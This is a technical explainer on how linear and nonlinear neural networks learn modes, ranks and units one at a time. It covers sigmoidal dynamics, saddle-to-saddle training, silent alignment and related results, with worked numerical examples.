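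Each mode's sigmoidal curve and the order in which the modes are learned both come from multiplying one layer's weights by another's, which makes a mode's growth depend on its current strength. A network with a single weight matrix, trained on the same four items, shows neither. Each of its modes starts at zero and follows $s(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$, so all of them reach half strength at $t \approx 0.69\tau$, whatever their singular values. Its output for a flying salmon stays at zero throughout.

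For a network with $D$ weight matrices that all start with the same small strength in a mode, Saxe and colleagues derive

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = D\,u^{2-2/D}\,(s-u)$$

Setting $D=1$ gives the curve for the single matrix, and $D=2$ gives the equation above. With three matrices and the same starting product of 0.001, the strongest mode in the four-item example reaches half strength at about 3.5 and the weakest at about 9.1. The modes are learned in the same order, but the wait is much longer and now grows as a power of $1/u_0$ instead of logarithmically.

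The factor $D$ in front partly offsets the slowing effect of depth, and in continuous time the learning time falls to zero as the depth goes to infinity. Real training takes finite steps, which have to get smaller as the network gets deeper to keep training stable. Taking this into account, Saxe and colleagues find that an infinitely deep network is slower than a shallow one by only a finite amount, roughly inversely proportional to the starting strength of the mode.

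They checked this on handwritten digits, with linear networks of 3 to 100 layers and twenty learning rates at each depth. The number of training steps levelled off with depth, as the calculation implied. But this result depends on a start without competition. Deeper networks took longer to train when they started from ordinary random weights, scaled in the usual way. Training time did not grow with depth when each layer started as a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the lengths of all vectors, not just typical ones.

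### How well the formula fits other networks

Nobody starts a network on the invariant manifold in practice, because that requires knowing the modes of the data in advance. So Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with networks that started from small random weights. They generated 32 items from a binary tree with five levels. Each of 1,000 features passed down the tree with a 10% chance of flipping at each branch, so items close together on the tree had similar features. They trained one network without an activation function and another with tanh, which maps its input to a value between −1 and 1. For the tanh network, they measured how strongly each mode of the data appeared in its input-output correlations at each point in training.

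The formula gave a reasonable approximation to both. Competition and the tanh function delayed learning relative to the formula, but the curves kept their sigmoid shape. Saxe and colleagues warn that the match with nonlinear networks is "likely to be problem dependent". Tanh helps because small starting weights make the inputs small throughout the network, and tanh is almost linear for small inputs, unlike ReLU, which has a kink at zero. They write that the solutions should not be expected to stay accurate once the weights are large enough for the nonlinearity to matter.

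Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, found the same order in linear networks that learned random linear maps with two or five modes, and similar results in nonlinear networks. But he also found that networks prepared for such problems by earlier training learned all the modes almost at once.

A more demanding comparison uses a task that no linear network can do. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer nonlinear network on five "skills". For each skill, the network had to find three particular bits in a string of 32 and report whether the number of ones among them was even or odd. The skills were equally hard, but some came up more often than others. In their model, each skill follows the same sigmoid as a mode, and its frequency helps set the speed. The fifth skill came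 up about a thirteenth as often as the first, so it should take about 13 times as long to learn.

The network first has to learn which bits matter, and the formula leaves this out. Nam and colleagues therefore trained the network on a single skill and found that it took 22 times as long as the formula predicted. After they corrected for this factor, the formula predicted when the network would acquire the other skills. This is good evidence that the sigmoid isn't specific to linear networks. But the correction includes the whole difficulty of finding the right bits, and it works for the other skills only because they are equally difficult.

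### Children's concepts

Children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, a pattern that psychologists call progressive differentiation. In earlier simulations, a nonlinear network that learned about plants and animals did the same. It separated the two groups first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The simulations didn't show why, since either the network or the particular toy dataset might have caused the pattern.

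In the 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues calculate the modes exactly for data generated from a branching tree, as in the earlier test. Each mode corresponds to a branching of the tree, and broader distinctions have larger singular values. With these values, the sigmoid formula implies progressive differentiation for any data of this type. It also implies periods of little change between rapid transitions, as some psychologists have described in children.

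Some children say that worms have bones, though nobody has taught them this, an error similar to the network's prediction that salmon can fly. Such errors would be puzzling if children learned each fact separately and steadily. They are common in the deep linear network, where they occur for any combination of item and property to which different modes contribute with opposite signs.

These matches are qualitative, since Saxe and colleagues do not fit the curves to measurements of children. They also assume that perceptual correlations matter little. In the four-item example, the canary's input is as different from the salmon's as it is from the oak's. But a child who sees a canary and a robin gets two similar inputs, so the child can already see some of the structure that the network has to learn from the properties.

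The network learns distinctions with larger singular values first, and a broad distinction need not have a larger singular value than a narrow one. Suppose the canary and the rose are also both brightly coloured and small, while the salmon and the oak are both dull and large. The split between canary and rose on one side and salmon and oak on the other has a singular value of $\sqrt5$, which is larger than the $\sqrt3$ for animals against plants. The network reaches half strength on size and colour at 1.72, and on animals against plants at 2.15 as before. Both splits are equally broad, and the order doesn't depend on which of them a biologist would consider more important.

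Saxe and colleagues use this freedom to address the well-known finding that people are quickest to name things at a middle level, calling something a bird sooner than an animal or a robin. In their model, a middle level gains an advantage if its categories differ sharply enough from one another, which raises the corresponding singular values. They also point out that naming experiments usually involve older children or adults, so the results needn't conflict with progressive differentiation in infants.

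The singular value also limits which categories the network can find at all. For a group of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ features, hidden among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features in total, the paper defines the coherence

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of such a feature inside the group and $q$ its probability elsewhere. Below $C=1$, the network doesn't learn the category. Above it, the network recovers the category more accurately as $C$ increases. If the first fraction equals 1, a group of 40 items with 40 common features is learnable among 1,000 items and 1,600 features.

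### Other starting weights

The formula fits small random weights fairly well, even though they aren't on the invariant manifold. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues, 2022) explains why by solving the two-layer equations without requiring the starting weights to match the modes of the data. The main condition is that the layers are balanced, $W_1W_1^\top = W_2^\top W_2$, which is the matrix version of $a^2 - b^2 = 0$. The paper tracks the products of the weight matrices with themselves and each other, rather than each matrix separately. These products obey an equation with a known solution.

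When training starts from small weights, the unwanted links between modes stay close to zero throughout, and the network settles into independent modes before any of them is large enough to affect the output much. With intermediate weights, an unwanted link can grow and then shrink, peaking at about the time the network has half learned the mode. With large weights, learning no longer follows sigmoid curves, and the network approaches the solution exponentially. Braun and colleagues compared their exact solution with simulations of 50 randomly chosen networks and found that the difference was smaller at smaller learning rates.

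Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, allow the layers to be unbalanced by a fixed amount, $W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top = \lambda I$. For a single mode, this means $b^2 - a^2 = \lambda$. Without the assumption that $a = b$, the strength of the mode obeys

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4u^2}\;(s-u)$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the square root is $2u$, and the solution is the sigmoid again. When $\lambda$ is large, the square root is practically constant, so $u$ approaches $s$ at the rate $|\lambda|/\tau$ and the singular value has no influence on the timing. In the four-item example with $\lambda = 10$, all the modes reach half strength together at a time of about 0.07. The network no longer learns the broad distinctions first, even though the data and the number of layers are the same.

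Researchers call these two extremes rich and lazy learning. In the rich regime, the network builds a hidden representation that reflects the task. In the lazy regime, its hidden representation hardly changes, and small adjustments to the weights are enough to fit the data. Dominé and colleagues find an intermediate form at large $\lambda$, in which the layer with large weights changes little and the layer with small weights takes on the structure of the task.

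With a target of 1, the balanced network ends with both weights at 1, while the network with $\lambda = 10$ ends with weights of about 0.31 and 3.18. The difference comes from how the weights were set at the start of training. Both networks compute the same function, so testing them on new inputs can't reveal it. Adding random noise to the weights can, because the resulting error grows with the sum of their squares, which is 2 in the balanced network and about 10 in the other. The shape of the learning curve also isn't a reliable guide to the outcome. Braun and colleagues found that networks that start with large but balanced weights learn quickly and exponentially, yet end up with the same task-specific representation as those that start with small ones.

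The conserved quantity also explains why a network can get stuck when the correct answer for a mode it has learned changes sign, as when someone corrects two swapped class labels. The network starts the new task with $a = -b$. Since $a^2 - b^2$ stays zero, $a$ and $b$ shrink together towards zero, where the gradient vanishes and, in exact arithmetic, the network gets stuck. In simulations, rounding errors eventually push it off this saddle, but Braun and colleagues found that learning slows drastically first. If $\lambda$ isn't zero, $a$ and $b$ can't both be zero, so the network avoids the saddle, and Dominé and colleagues show that it learns the reversed task reliably.

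### What each assumption contributes

The original derivation rests on the following assumptions.

| Assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| No activation function | Correlations capture everything relevant about the data, and the modes stay the same throughout training |
| Squared error | Growth slows in proportion to the remaining error and stops at $s$ |
| Whitened inputs | The singular value alone sets both the speed and the final strength of a mode |
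| Very small steps, using all the data | Training follows a differential equation, and $a^2-b^2$ stays constant |
| Small starting weights | Modes begin with a long wait and arrive at clearly separate times |
| A separate hidden direction for each mode | Modes do not interfere, so each has its own exact solution |
| Balanced layers | A mode's growth is proportional to its current strength, which produces the sigmoid and the order |
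| At least as many hidden neurons as modes | The network eventually learns every mode, and not just the strongest ones |

Braun and colleagues show that the assumption of separate hidden directions is mostly a convenience, since small weights lead to nearly the same result. The balance assumption matters more, because without it the order can vanish.

Real data most obviously violate the whitening assumption. If the inputs vary by different amounts along the directions of the modes, the equation becomes $\tau\,du/dt = 2u(s - du)$, where $d$ is the variance of the input along that direction. The correlation $s$ is this variance times the correct slope. An input with variance 4 and a slope of 1 therefore has $s = 4$, and the network learns it before an input with variance 1 and a slope of 3. The order of learning thus depends on both how much an input varies and how strongly it affects the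 output. If the input correlations don't line up with the modes, the modes no longer evolve separately.

### Words from Wikipedia

Word embeddings are a favourable case for such a theory, even though words differ enormously in frequency and their correlations are messy. An embedding model such as word2vec gives each word a vector and adjusts the vectors so that words which often occur near each other have a large dot product. The model has no activation function between its layers, so it is a two-layer linear network with an unusual loss.

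Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replace the word2vec loss with an approximation that is accurate when the vectors are small, as they are early in training. They also choose particular weights for the word pairs, which reduces the influence of very common ones. With these two changes, training amounts to fitting the dot products of the vectors to a table of numbers

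$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_iP_j$ is what it would be if words occurred independently. Two words that turn up together exactly as often as chance would suggest get 0. If they turn up together three times as often, they get 1, and if they never do, −2.

The modes of this table replace the modes of $\Sigma^{yx}$. When the vectors start out random and very small, the model learns these modes one at a time, strongest first, each along a sigmoid. This derivation makes no assumption about the statistics of the text. The reweighting replaces the earlier whitening, and Karkada and colleagues suggest that the tricks word2vec's designers used to reduce the influence of frequent words have much the same effect.

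They trained both models on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 numbers. The words closest to the strongest feature are names such as Jones, Scott, David and Frank, which are typical of biographies. The second feature is about government (council, national, established), the third is about geography (located, adjacent, road), and the eleventh or so is about war. These are topics many Wikipedia articles have in common, much as growing and moving were in the four-item example. By the hundredth feature, the nearest words no longer have an obvious theme.

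The predicted growth of the modes closely matches the simplified model, even though the experiment used random batches, finite steps and fairly large starting vectors. The simplified model does nearly as well as word2vec on a standard test of analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?), scoring 65.1% to word2vec's 68.0%. When Karkada and colleagues made the two changes separately, the approximate loss barely affected how the modes grew. The reweighting produced the clean separation between modes, which mix slightly in ordinary word2vec.

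The loss can also be reweighted in other ways. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the linear theory to predicting the next word, and gives a weighted squared loss under which the model learns all the modes at the same time. So the order in which an embedding model learns topics depends on both the text and the loss.

Considering how word2vec is trained also gives a better account of the finished model. Theorists already knew which dot products would minimise its loss if the vectors could be as long as the vocabulary. But an approximation around the starting point describes the trained vectors much better than the closest fit to this ideal with only 200 numbers per word. Vectors made from that fit score 8.4% on the analogies and the best previous variant scores 50.6%, while factorising $M$ gives 66.3%. According to Karkada and colleagues, the ideal solution lies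 at the far end of a very wide and shallow basin, and training doesn't get near it in any reasonable time.

The analogies appear gradually. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that the top modes of a closely related table already contain the pattern, which strengthens and then levels off as more modes are included. The pattern survives even when every word pair involved in the relation is deleted from the text. Karkada and colleagues find that the difference between words such as "went" and "going" is concentrated in a few of the strong modes, several of which relate to history or change over time. The early modes therefore add mostly signal, while later ones add more and more noise. The difference vectors for such pairs then become less alike, but the model can still pick the right word because the competing words also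 move further apart.

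## How linear networks gain rank one step at a time

The sigmoid formula gives the time at which the network learns each mode, provided that every mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer. With random weights, each hidden neuron instead starts with a little of every mode. If the initial weights are small enough, the network still learns the modes one after another, and its rank rises in steps. The reason depends on where training can stall and how fast it escapes.

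### Why a half-trained network can stall

Assume whitened inputs again, and suppose a two-layer network has fully learned the $k$ strongest modes and nothing else. It then computes the truncated singular value decomposition of the target, which is the sum of the first $k$ modes. The remaining error consists of the missing ones:

$$\Sigma^{yx} - W_2W_1 = \sum_{\alpha>k} s_\alpha\,p_\alpha q_\alpha^\top$$

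where $q_\alpha$ is the input direction of mode $\alpha$ and $p_\alpha$ its output direction. Each layer changes by this error multiplied by the other layer's weights. But those weights lie entirely along the learned directions, which are at right angles to the missing ones. Both products are therefore zero, and training stops.

The loss can still fall from there. If a spare hidden neuron has a small weight $a$ from a missing mode's input direction and a small weight $b$ to that mode's output direction, the mode's share of the squared error changes from $s^2$ to $(s-ab)^2$. This gives the same saddle as in the two-weight network. Zhang and colleagues cite Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik's 1989 work on linear networks for the general result that these incomplete solutions are saddles.

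This argument applies to any incomplete set of learned modes, not just the strongest ones. In the four-item example, a network that had learned only the difference between the canary and the salmon would be just as stuck. Four modes have sixteen possible subsets, and fifteen of them correspond to saddles. From a small start, training passes near only three of these saddles: the one with no modes, the one with the strongest mode, and the one with the strongest two. Learning a mode reduces the squared error by the square of the mode's singular value, so the error falls from 12 to 5, then to 2, then to 0. The loss landscape alone doesn't explain why training takes this route.

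### Growth from a random start

Near zero, the product $W_2W_1$ is much smaller than either factor, so we can drop it from the equations. Consider one hidden neuron with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weights $v$, both vectors, and set $\tau = 1$. Then

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (\Sigma^{yx})^\top v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \Sigma^{yx}w$$

No other neuron appears in these equations, so each neuron evolves independently. The part of its weights that lies along both directions of mode $\alpha$ with matching signs grows as $e^{s_\alpha t}$, and the part with opposite signs shrinks at the same rate. The neuron starts with a random mixture of modes, and the strongest mode gradually dominates because it grows fastest.

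If all the weights start at about $\epsilon$, the strongest mode reaches order one at a time of about $\ln(1/\epsilon)/s_1$. By then, the weights along the second mode have grown to about

$$\epsilon\, e^{s_2t} = \epsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}$$

Zhang and colleagues prove this for the simplified equations with Gaussian random starting weights. How well the modes separate depends on the ratio of their singular values. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a second singular value half the first, the second mode's weights are at about 0.03 when the first mode arrives, which is a clear separation. If the ratio is 0.9, they are at about 0.5, and the network learns both modes at nearly the same time. The weights would have to start at $10^{-15}$ to bring that 0.5 down to 0.03. The top two modes in the four-item example have a ratio of 0.65, which gives about 0.09 with $\epsilon = 0.001$.

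When one mode dominates, the incoming weights of every neuron are nearly multiples of a single vector, and the outgoing weights are nearly multiples of another. The neurons then compute scaled copies of the same function, so the network behaves as if it had only one neuron. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient flow preserves this proportionality exactly, so weights with this property form an invariant manifold. Training that starts close to the manifold follows it towards the best single-neuron solution, which is the first truncated decomposition and a saddle of the full network. The remaining error no longer contains the strongest mode, so the same argument applies to the other modes, and the second strongest now grows fastest.

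Rank can rise by more than one at a time when modes have equal singular values. The canary/salmon split and the oak/rose split both have a singular value of 1, so they grow at the same rate. Random initial weights will put one of them ahead. If its weights start out twice as large as the other's, it is learned about 0.7 time units earlier. This lead stays the same as the initial weights get smaller, while the waits between modes with unequal singular values keep growing. In the limit of small initial weights, the two splits are therefore learned together, and the rank goes from 0 to 1 to 2 to 4. If all the singular values were equal, the network would go from rank zero to full rank after a single plateau.

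### Waits and jumps

The modes don't take turns growing. While the network sits near one saddle, all the missing modes grow at their own rates, and each becomes visible at a time of about $\ln(1/\epsilon)/s_\alpha$. The wait between two successive modes is therefore about

$$\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{1}{s_{k+1}}-\frac{1}{s_k}\right)$$

For the four items, with $\epsilon = 0.001$, the arrival times are 2.6, 4.0 and 6.9. A mode's jump from 10% to 90% of its final strength takes about $2.2/s$ time units, whatever $\epsilon$ is.

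The plateaus can therefore be hard to see. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the second mode arrives 1.4 units after the first and takes 1.3 units to climb, so the loss hardly has time to level off between them. At $\epsilon = 10^{-20}$, the gap is 9.2 units and the climb still takes 1.3. Theorists who want clearly separated steps use starting weights this small.

Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, measured time in units of $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ and showed that the staircase becomes exact as the starting weights go to zero. Each mode's curve turns into a step at $1/s$, which puts the steps in the four-item example at 0.38, 0.58 and 1. Between steps, the network computes the best fit possible at its current rank. They proved this for gradient flow and for gradient descent with small finite step sizes, and slightly relaxed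 the assumption of whitened inputs. Their proof covers the whole sequence of steps, but it assumes that the starting weights match the modes of the data, so it doesn't apply to a random start.

Extra layers, which lengthen the waits, also sharpen the separation. With three weight matrices, suppose that a mode has the same small weight $a$ in each layer. Its growth is then $da/dt = sa^2$, which gives

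$$a(t) = \frac{1}{1/\epsilon - st}$$

The strongest mode grows sharply at a time of about $1/(\epsilon s_1)$, when the second mode's weights are still at $\epsilon/(1-s_2/s_1)$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $s_2/s_1 = 0.9$, the second mode's weights are at 0.01, compared with 0.5 for two matrices. However, the strongest mode's sharp growth comes later, at about $1000/s_1$ instead of $7/s_1$.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) gives the general version of this result for simplified linear models. A model of depth two learns modes separately only if its starting weights are exponentially small, while deeper models need only polynomially small ones. This makes one-at-a-time learning more plausible at the starting scales people use, at least when the starting weights line up with the modes, as they do in this calculation.

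### Greedy low-rank learning

In the examples so far, the data determine the final map completely, and the order of learning affects only the timing. In other problems, many solutions fit the data equally well, and the order can affect which one the network learns.

In matrix completion, a standard case, we know some entries of a matrix and want to fill in the rest, assuming its rank is low. One method writes the unknown matrix as a product of two factors and trains both by gradient descent on the known entries. This product is a two-layer linear network with an unusual loss. Even when the factors are large enough to represent any matrix, training from small starting weights tends to produce a low-rank one.

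Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, explain this by comparing gradient flow with an algorithm that they call greedy low-rank learning. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from the zero matrix and find the direction in which adding a small rank-one piece lowers the loss fastest.
2. Add a tiny piece in that direction and train at rank one until the gradient vanishes.
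3. If the result isn't a global minimum, find the best direction again, allow one more rank, and continue.

The earlier pieces keep moving during later stages, so a direction the algorithm found at rank one can turn at rank two. Each new direction also depends on the error at the current solution, which depends on everything learned before it, so the list of modes isn't fixed in advance.

Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) had conjectured that gradient flow from tiny weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Li and colleagues refute this with a four-by-four matrix in which six entries are known, each either 1 or 100. The rest can be filled in to give a rank-two matrix with a nuclear norm of 400, or a rank-one matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient flow from vanishingly small weights finds the rank-one matrix, whose filled-in entries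 include values as large as 10,000 even though much smaller ones would do. This might be puzzling from the finished matrix alone, but it happens because training fits a rank-one matrix before trying higher ranks, and a rank-one matrix is enough to match the known entries.

The proof is complete in that example because it needs only one stage. For problems that need more stages, Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow follows the algorithm through the first stage if one direction is strictly the best. For each later stage, they have to assume that the flow approaches the saddle with some weight already on the next direction. Their experiments suggest that this assumption usually holds. They trained on 30% of the entries of a 20-by-20 matrix of rank three, with 20 random starts at each starting scale, and gradient descent's path came closer to the algorithm's path as the scale shrank.

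### What remains a conjecture for deep networks

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied the same question for any number of layers, a general convex loss and ordinary random starting weights, without requiring balanced layers. They proved that as the starting weights shrink to zero, gradient flow goes from the saddle at the origin to a saddle of rank one, along a path on which the network acts as if each hidden layer had one neuron. This happens with probability one for networks with up to three weight matrices, but for deeper ones they could guarantee only a probability of at least one half, because they couldn't rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at saddles connected to it.

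They only conjecture that, after the first jump, the network goes on to a saddle of rank two, then rank three, and so on until it reaches a solution. They give two reasons why the proof for the first jump doesn't simply repeat. First, the flow might arrive at the next saddle from a direction with nothing left along the mode that should grow next. A random start rules this out at the origin, but the weights are no longer random by the time the network reaches the second saddle. (Adding a little noise near each saddle would avoid the problem, but that is a different training method.) The second reason applies only to deep networks. At the origin, the weights are small in every layer and the loss has a simple form. At a rank-one saddle, some weights are large, and the loss curves upwards along what the network has already learned but stays very flat along what it hasn't.

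The experiments are consistent with the conjecture. Jacot and colleagues trained a network with four weight matrices and 100 neurons per hidden layer to complete a 10-by-10 matrix of rank three, and the loss curve had three plateaus. In another test, they trained a network on 20% of the entries of a 30-by-30 matrix of rank one. When the weights started small, the error on the missing entries approached zero, but when they started large, the network ended with almost full rank and its predictions for those entries were no better than filling in zeros. The scale of the starting weights therefore affects the rank of the finished network as well as the shape of its loss curve.

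Whether the starting weights count as small depends on the width of the network. If their variance shrinks faster than one over the width, a wider network starts closer to a saddle. If it shrinks more slowly, a wider network starts closer to a global minimum and never comes near the saddles, which is the lazy regime of the previous section.

### Silent alignment

The strongest mode dominates each neuron's mixture long before the loss drops noticeably. If the weights in the four-item example start at one millionth, those along the first mode outgrow those along the second by a factor of $e^{(s_1-s_2)t}$, which is nearly ten at time 2.5. By then, they have outgrown those along the two weakest modes by a factor of about 60. Yet the largest weights are still below 0.001, and the squared error has fallen from 12 by only a few millionths. The loss starts to drop noticeably at around time 5. Smaller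 starting weights would delay the drop further, but the weights would turn towards the first mode just as quickly.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan named this effect silent alignment in 2022. Martin, Bach and Biroli analysed it in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (October 2026) for large networks, in which the numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs grow in proportion and there may be hundreds of modes to learn. They assume whitened inputs. The second layer starts at zero, and the first starts with small weights in random directions unrelated to the data.

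They find two separate timescales. The directions of the network's map first line up with those of the data, in a time that doesn't depend on the starting scale, while the loss stays at its initial value. The singular values grow only later, at times proportional to the logarithm of one over the starting scale. Simulations with 500 inputs follow the calculated curves closely.

The speed of alignment depends on the gaps between singular values. If a gap separates the strongest modes from the rest, the misalignment between them shrinks exponentially. In a large network, the singular values may form a continuous band. Neighbouring modes then grow at almost the same rate, so Martin and colleagues can guarantee only that the misalignment shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

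With few modes, the loss falls in visible steps, but when very many modes form a continuous band, the steps merge into a smooth decline. At time $t$, the network has learned the modes with singular values above about $\ln(1/\epsilon)/t$ and practically nothing of those below. This threshold falls over time, stopping early if the network has learned as many modes as it has hidden neurons. The absence of plateaus in the loss curve therefore doesn't rule out strictly ordered learning.

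Martin and colleagues call the loss "a poor clock" for this reason. They also warn that someone who sees a flat loss may raise the learning rate to speed up training, which could disturb the alignment that is taking place. Gopalani and Hu saw a transformer's attention pattern change during a plateau, which may be a similar case, although the linear theory doesn't cover transformers.

### How far the full proofs reach

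Martin and colleagues also give the complete sequence of saddles for two-layer networks with whitened inputs, from their random start. They can do this because an exact solution for the products of the weight matrices shows directly that the flow never arrives from a bad direction. They present this part as a known phenomenon that Gidel and colleagues and others had already described. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) addresses the full list of saddles and jump times in a simpler model, the diagonal linear network, where each input has its own chain of weights and the network gains inputs instead of rank.

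Without whitened inputs, Martin and colleagues expect early alignment to still occur, because the correlations among the inputs drop out of the equations while the weights are tiny. But the later order of learning may then depend on the path training takes, rather than being fixed in advance by the singular values. For deeper networks with a single output, Atanasov and colleagues observed in simulations that alignment still comes before growth, but the two timescales are no longer clearly separate. There is still no rigorous account of this.

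*Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, November 2026) proves a similar result for tensors, which are arrays with three or more indices, where a matrix has two. The model adds up several units, each a product of three or more weight vectors. Its target is a sum of components at right angles to one another, much like the modes of a matrix. As the starting weights go to zero, the model learns these components one at a time in sudden jumps, and the proof covers the trajectory from the first jump to the last.

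However, the strengths of the components alone no longer determine the order. In a two-layer linear network, starting with 20% more weight on a component shortens the wait by only about $0.18/s$, which is negligible next to the total of $\ln(1/\epsilon)/s$. With three factors, a weight that starts at $\epsilon$ starts growing quickly at about $1/(\epsilon s)$, as in the three-layer calculation above. Starting 20% higher then shortens the wait by a sixth, which is enough to overtake a component that is 10% stronger. Shrinking all the starting weights together doesn't restore the order by strength, because the ratios between them stay the same.

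Yarotsky and colleagues show that the jumps follow a simple rule. Each pairing of a unit with a component has a potential take-off time, which depends on the unit's random starting weights and the component's strength. In order of these times, each pairing produces a jump unless an earlier jump has already taken its unit or component. A model with fewer units than components learns one component per unit, but not necessarily the strongest ones.

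Addition with a remainder, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 17, fits this description exactly if the weights are complex numbers. The complete addition table then splits into wave-like components of equal strength, so the model learns them in an entirely random order. The loss curve is still predictable for large tables, and its shape depends only on the ratio of units to components once time is suitably rescaled. With real weights, the waves come in pairs that the proof can't separate. Yarotsky and colleagues conjecture that the model learns each pair in several stages, interleaved with those of other pairs.

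## How nonlinear networks and attention layers gain units one at a time

A nonlinear network whose weights start small often brings its units into use one at a time, with a plateau in the loss before each. It has no fixed list of modes to learn, because it doesn't compute a matrix. Zhang and colleagues trace this unit-by-unit learning in many architectures to two properties of gradient flow. First, a wide network contains the solutions of narrower networks as points where training can stall. Second, paths connect these points, and along them the wide network behaves like a narrow one.

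### A one-neuron solution in a two-neuron network

Suppose the input is a single number $x$, distributed symmetrically around zero with unit variance. The correct output is $2x$ when $x$ is positive and $-x$ when it is negative. A network with one ReLU neuron computes $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ux)$, so it can fit only one side of zero. If $u$ is positive, the best fit, for example $u = v = \sqrt2$, gives the right answer for positive inputs and zero for negative ones.

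One way to add a second neuron without changing what the network computes is to set both of its weights to zero. Another is to give it the same incoming weight as the first neuron and split the first neuron's outgoing weight between them, say 30% to one and 70% to the other. The gradient is zero in both cases. In the first, changing just one of the new neuron's weights has no effect on the output, because the other is still zero. In the second, the two neurons are active only where the error is already zero.

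Zhang and colleagues prove that any point with zero gradient in a narrow network gives rise to zero-gradient points in a wider one, whether the units are neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari had found two ways to construct these points for fully connected networks in 2000. The new theorem adds others for units with special properties, such as ReLU neurons, whose output doubles when their incoming weights double.

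Not all of these points are saddles. If the second neuron's weights are zero, the loss can still fall, because a small negative incoming weight and a small positive outgoing weight would start to fit the negative inputs. If the two neurons are copies, both output zero on negative inputs and still do after any small change to their weights. That point is a local minimum, so gradient flow would never leave it.

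The paths between saddles are invariant manifolds. A neuron with both weights at exactly zero gets no gradient, so it stays there. Two neurons with identical weights get identical gradients and stay identical, and ReLU neurons whose weights are proportional stay proportional. In each case, one neuron could compute the same function as the two together. With the second neuron at zero, for example, training moves from the saddle at the origin to the one-neuron solution. A small change to the second neuron's weights then lets training move toward the full solution.

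Training can also follow such a path approximately. If the first neuron starts with both weights at 0.001, and the second with an incoming weight of −0.001 and an outgoing weight of 0.001, each side of the problem acts as a separate two-weight network. The positive side grows twice as fast because its slope is twice as steep. The first neuron is halfway to its target at time 7.3 and the second at 13.8. Between these times, the network computes almost exactly the one-neuron solution. The loss falls from 1.25 to 0.25 as the first neuron grows, then to 0 as the second grows.

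The two theorems show that the saddles and the paths exist, but not that training from a random start stays close to the paths. Staying close requires something to grow much faster than everything else. In linear networks, this is the strongest mode, which grows in all the neurons at once. In some other networks, it is a single unit.

### How one unit outgrows the rest

Take a neuron that squares its weighted input. Near zero, it behaves like three small weights in a row, because the incoming weights count twice and the outgoing weight once. The simplest equation of this kind is

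$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2, \qquad v(t) = \frac{1}{1/v(0) - t}$$

Different units start at different sizes. Suppose one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.008. The first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is only at 0.038, so the first has gone from 25% larger to 26 times larger. If both had grown at the same constant percentage rate, as in a two-layer linear network, the second would have been at 0.8 when the first reached 1.

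If both start ten times smaller, the lead becomes a factor of about 250. The second unit never grows beyond about five times its starting size before the first becomes large. Zhang and colleagues derive the corresponding result for networks with one output whose units are quadratic in their weights. They assume Gaussian random starting weights and a data matrix with both positive and negative eigenvalues, and they drop the terms that are negligible near zero. When one unit reaches order one, the others are still about as small as they started, so the network is close to the manifold on which only one unit is active. After this unit has settled, the largest remaining unit outgrows the others in the same way.

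In the finished network, each learned mode is spread over all the neurons if directions separated during training, whereas each learned feature sits in one neuron or head if units separated. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network of the second kind is easier to prune.

### What "simple" means, and how much of this is proved

In this theory, a solution is simple if the architecture can express it with few units, so what counts as simple varies between architectures.

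| Architecture | Simpler solutions have | What separates during a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | Lower rank | Directions |
| Linear, convolutional | Fewer kernels | Directions |
| ReLU | Fewer kinks | Directions (conjectured) |
| Quadratic neurons | Fewer active neurons | Units |
| Linear attention | Fewer active heads | Units |

A kink is a place where the slope of the output changes abruptly because a ReLU neuron switches on or off. (Both neurons in the example above switch at zero, so their kinks coincide.)

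The embedded points and invariant manifolds provably exist, including in deep networks. The results about which direction or unit dominates are for two-layer networks and describe simplified equations near a saddle. Zhang and colleagues describe the argument that training then moves from saddle to saddle as heuristic. They conjecture that units also separate when the output depends on a higher power of the weights, and a simulation with cubic neurons was consistent with this.

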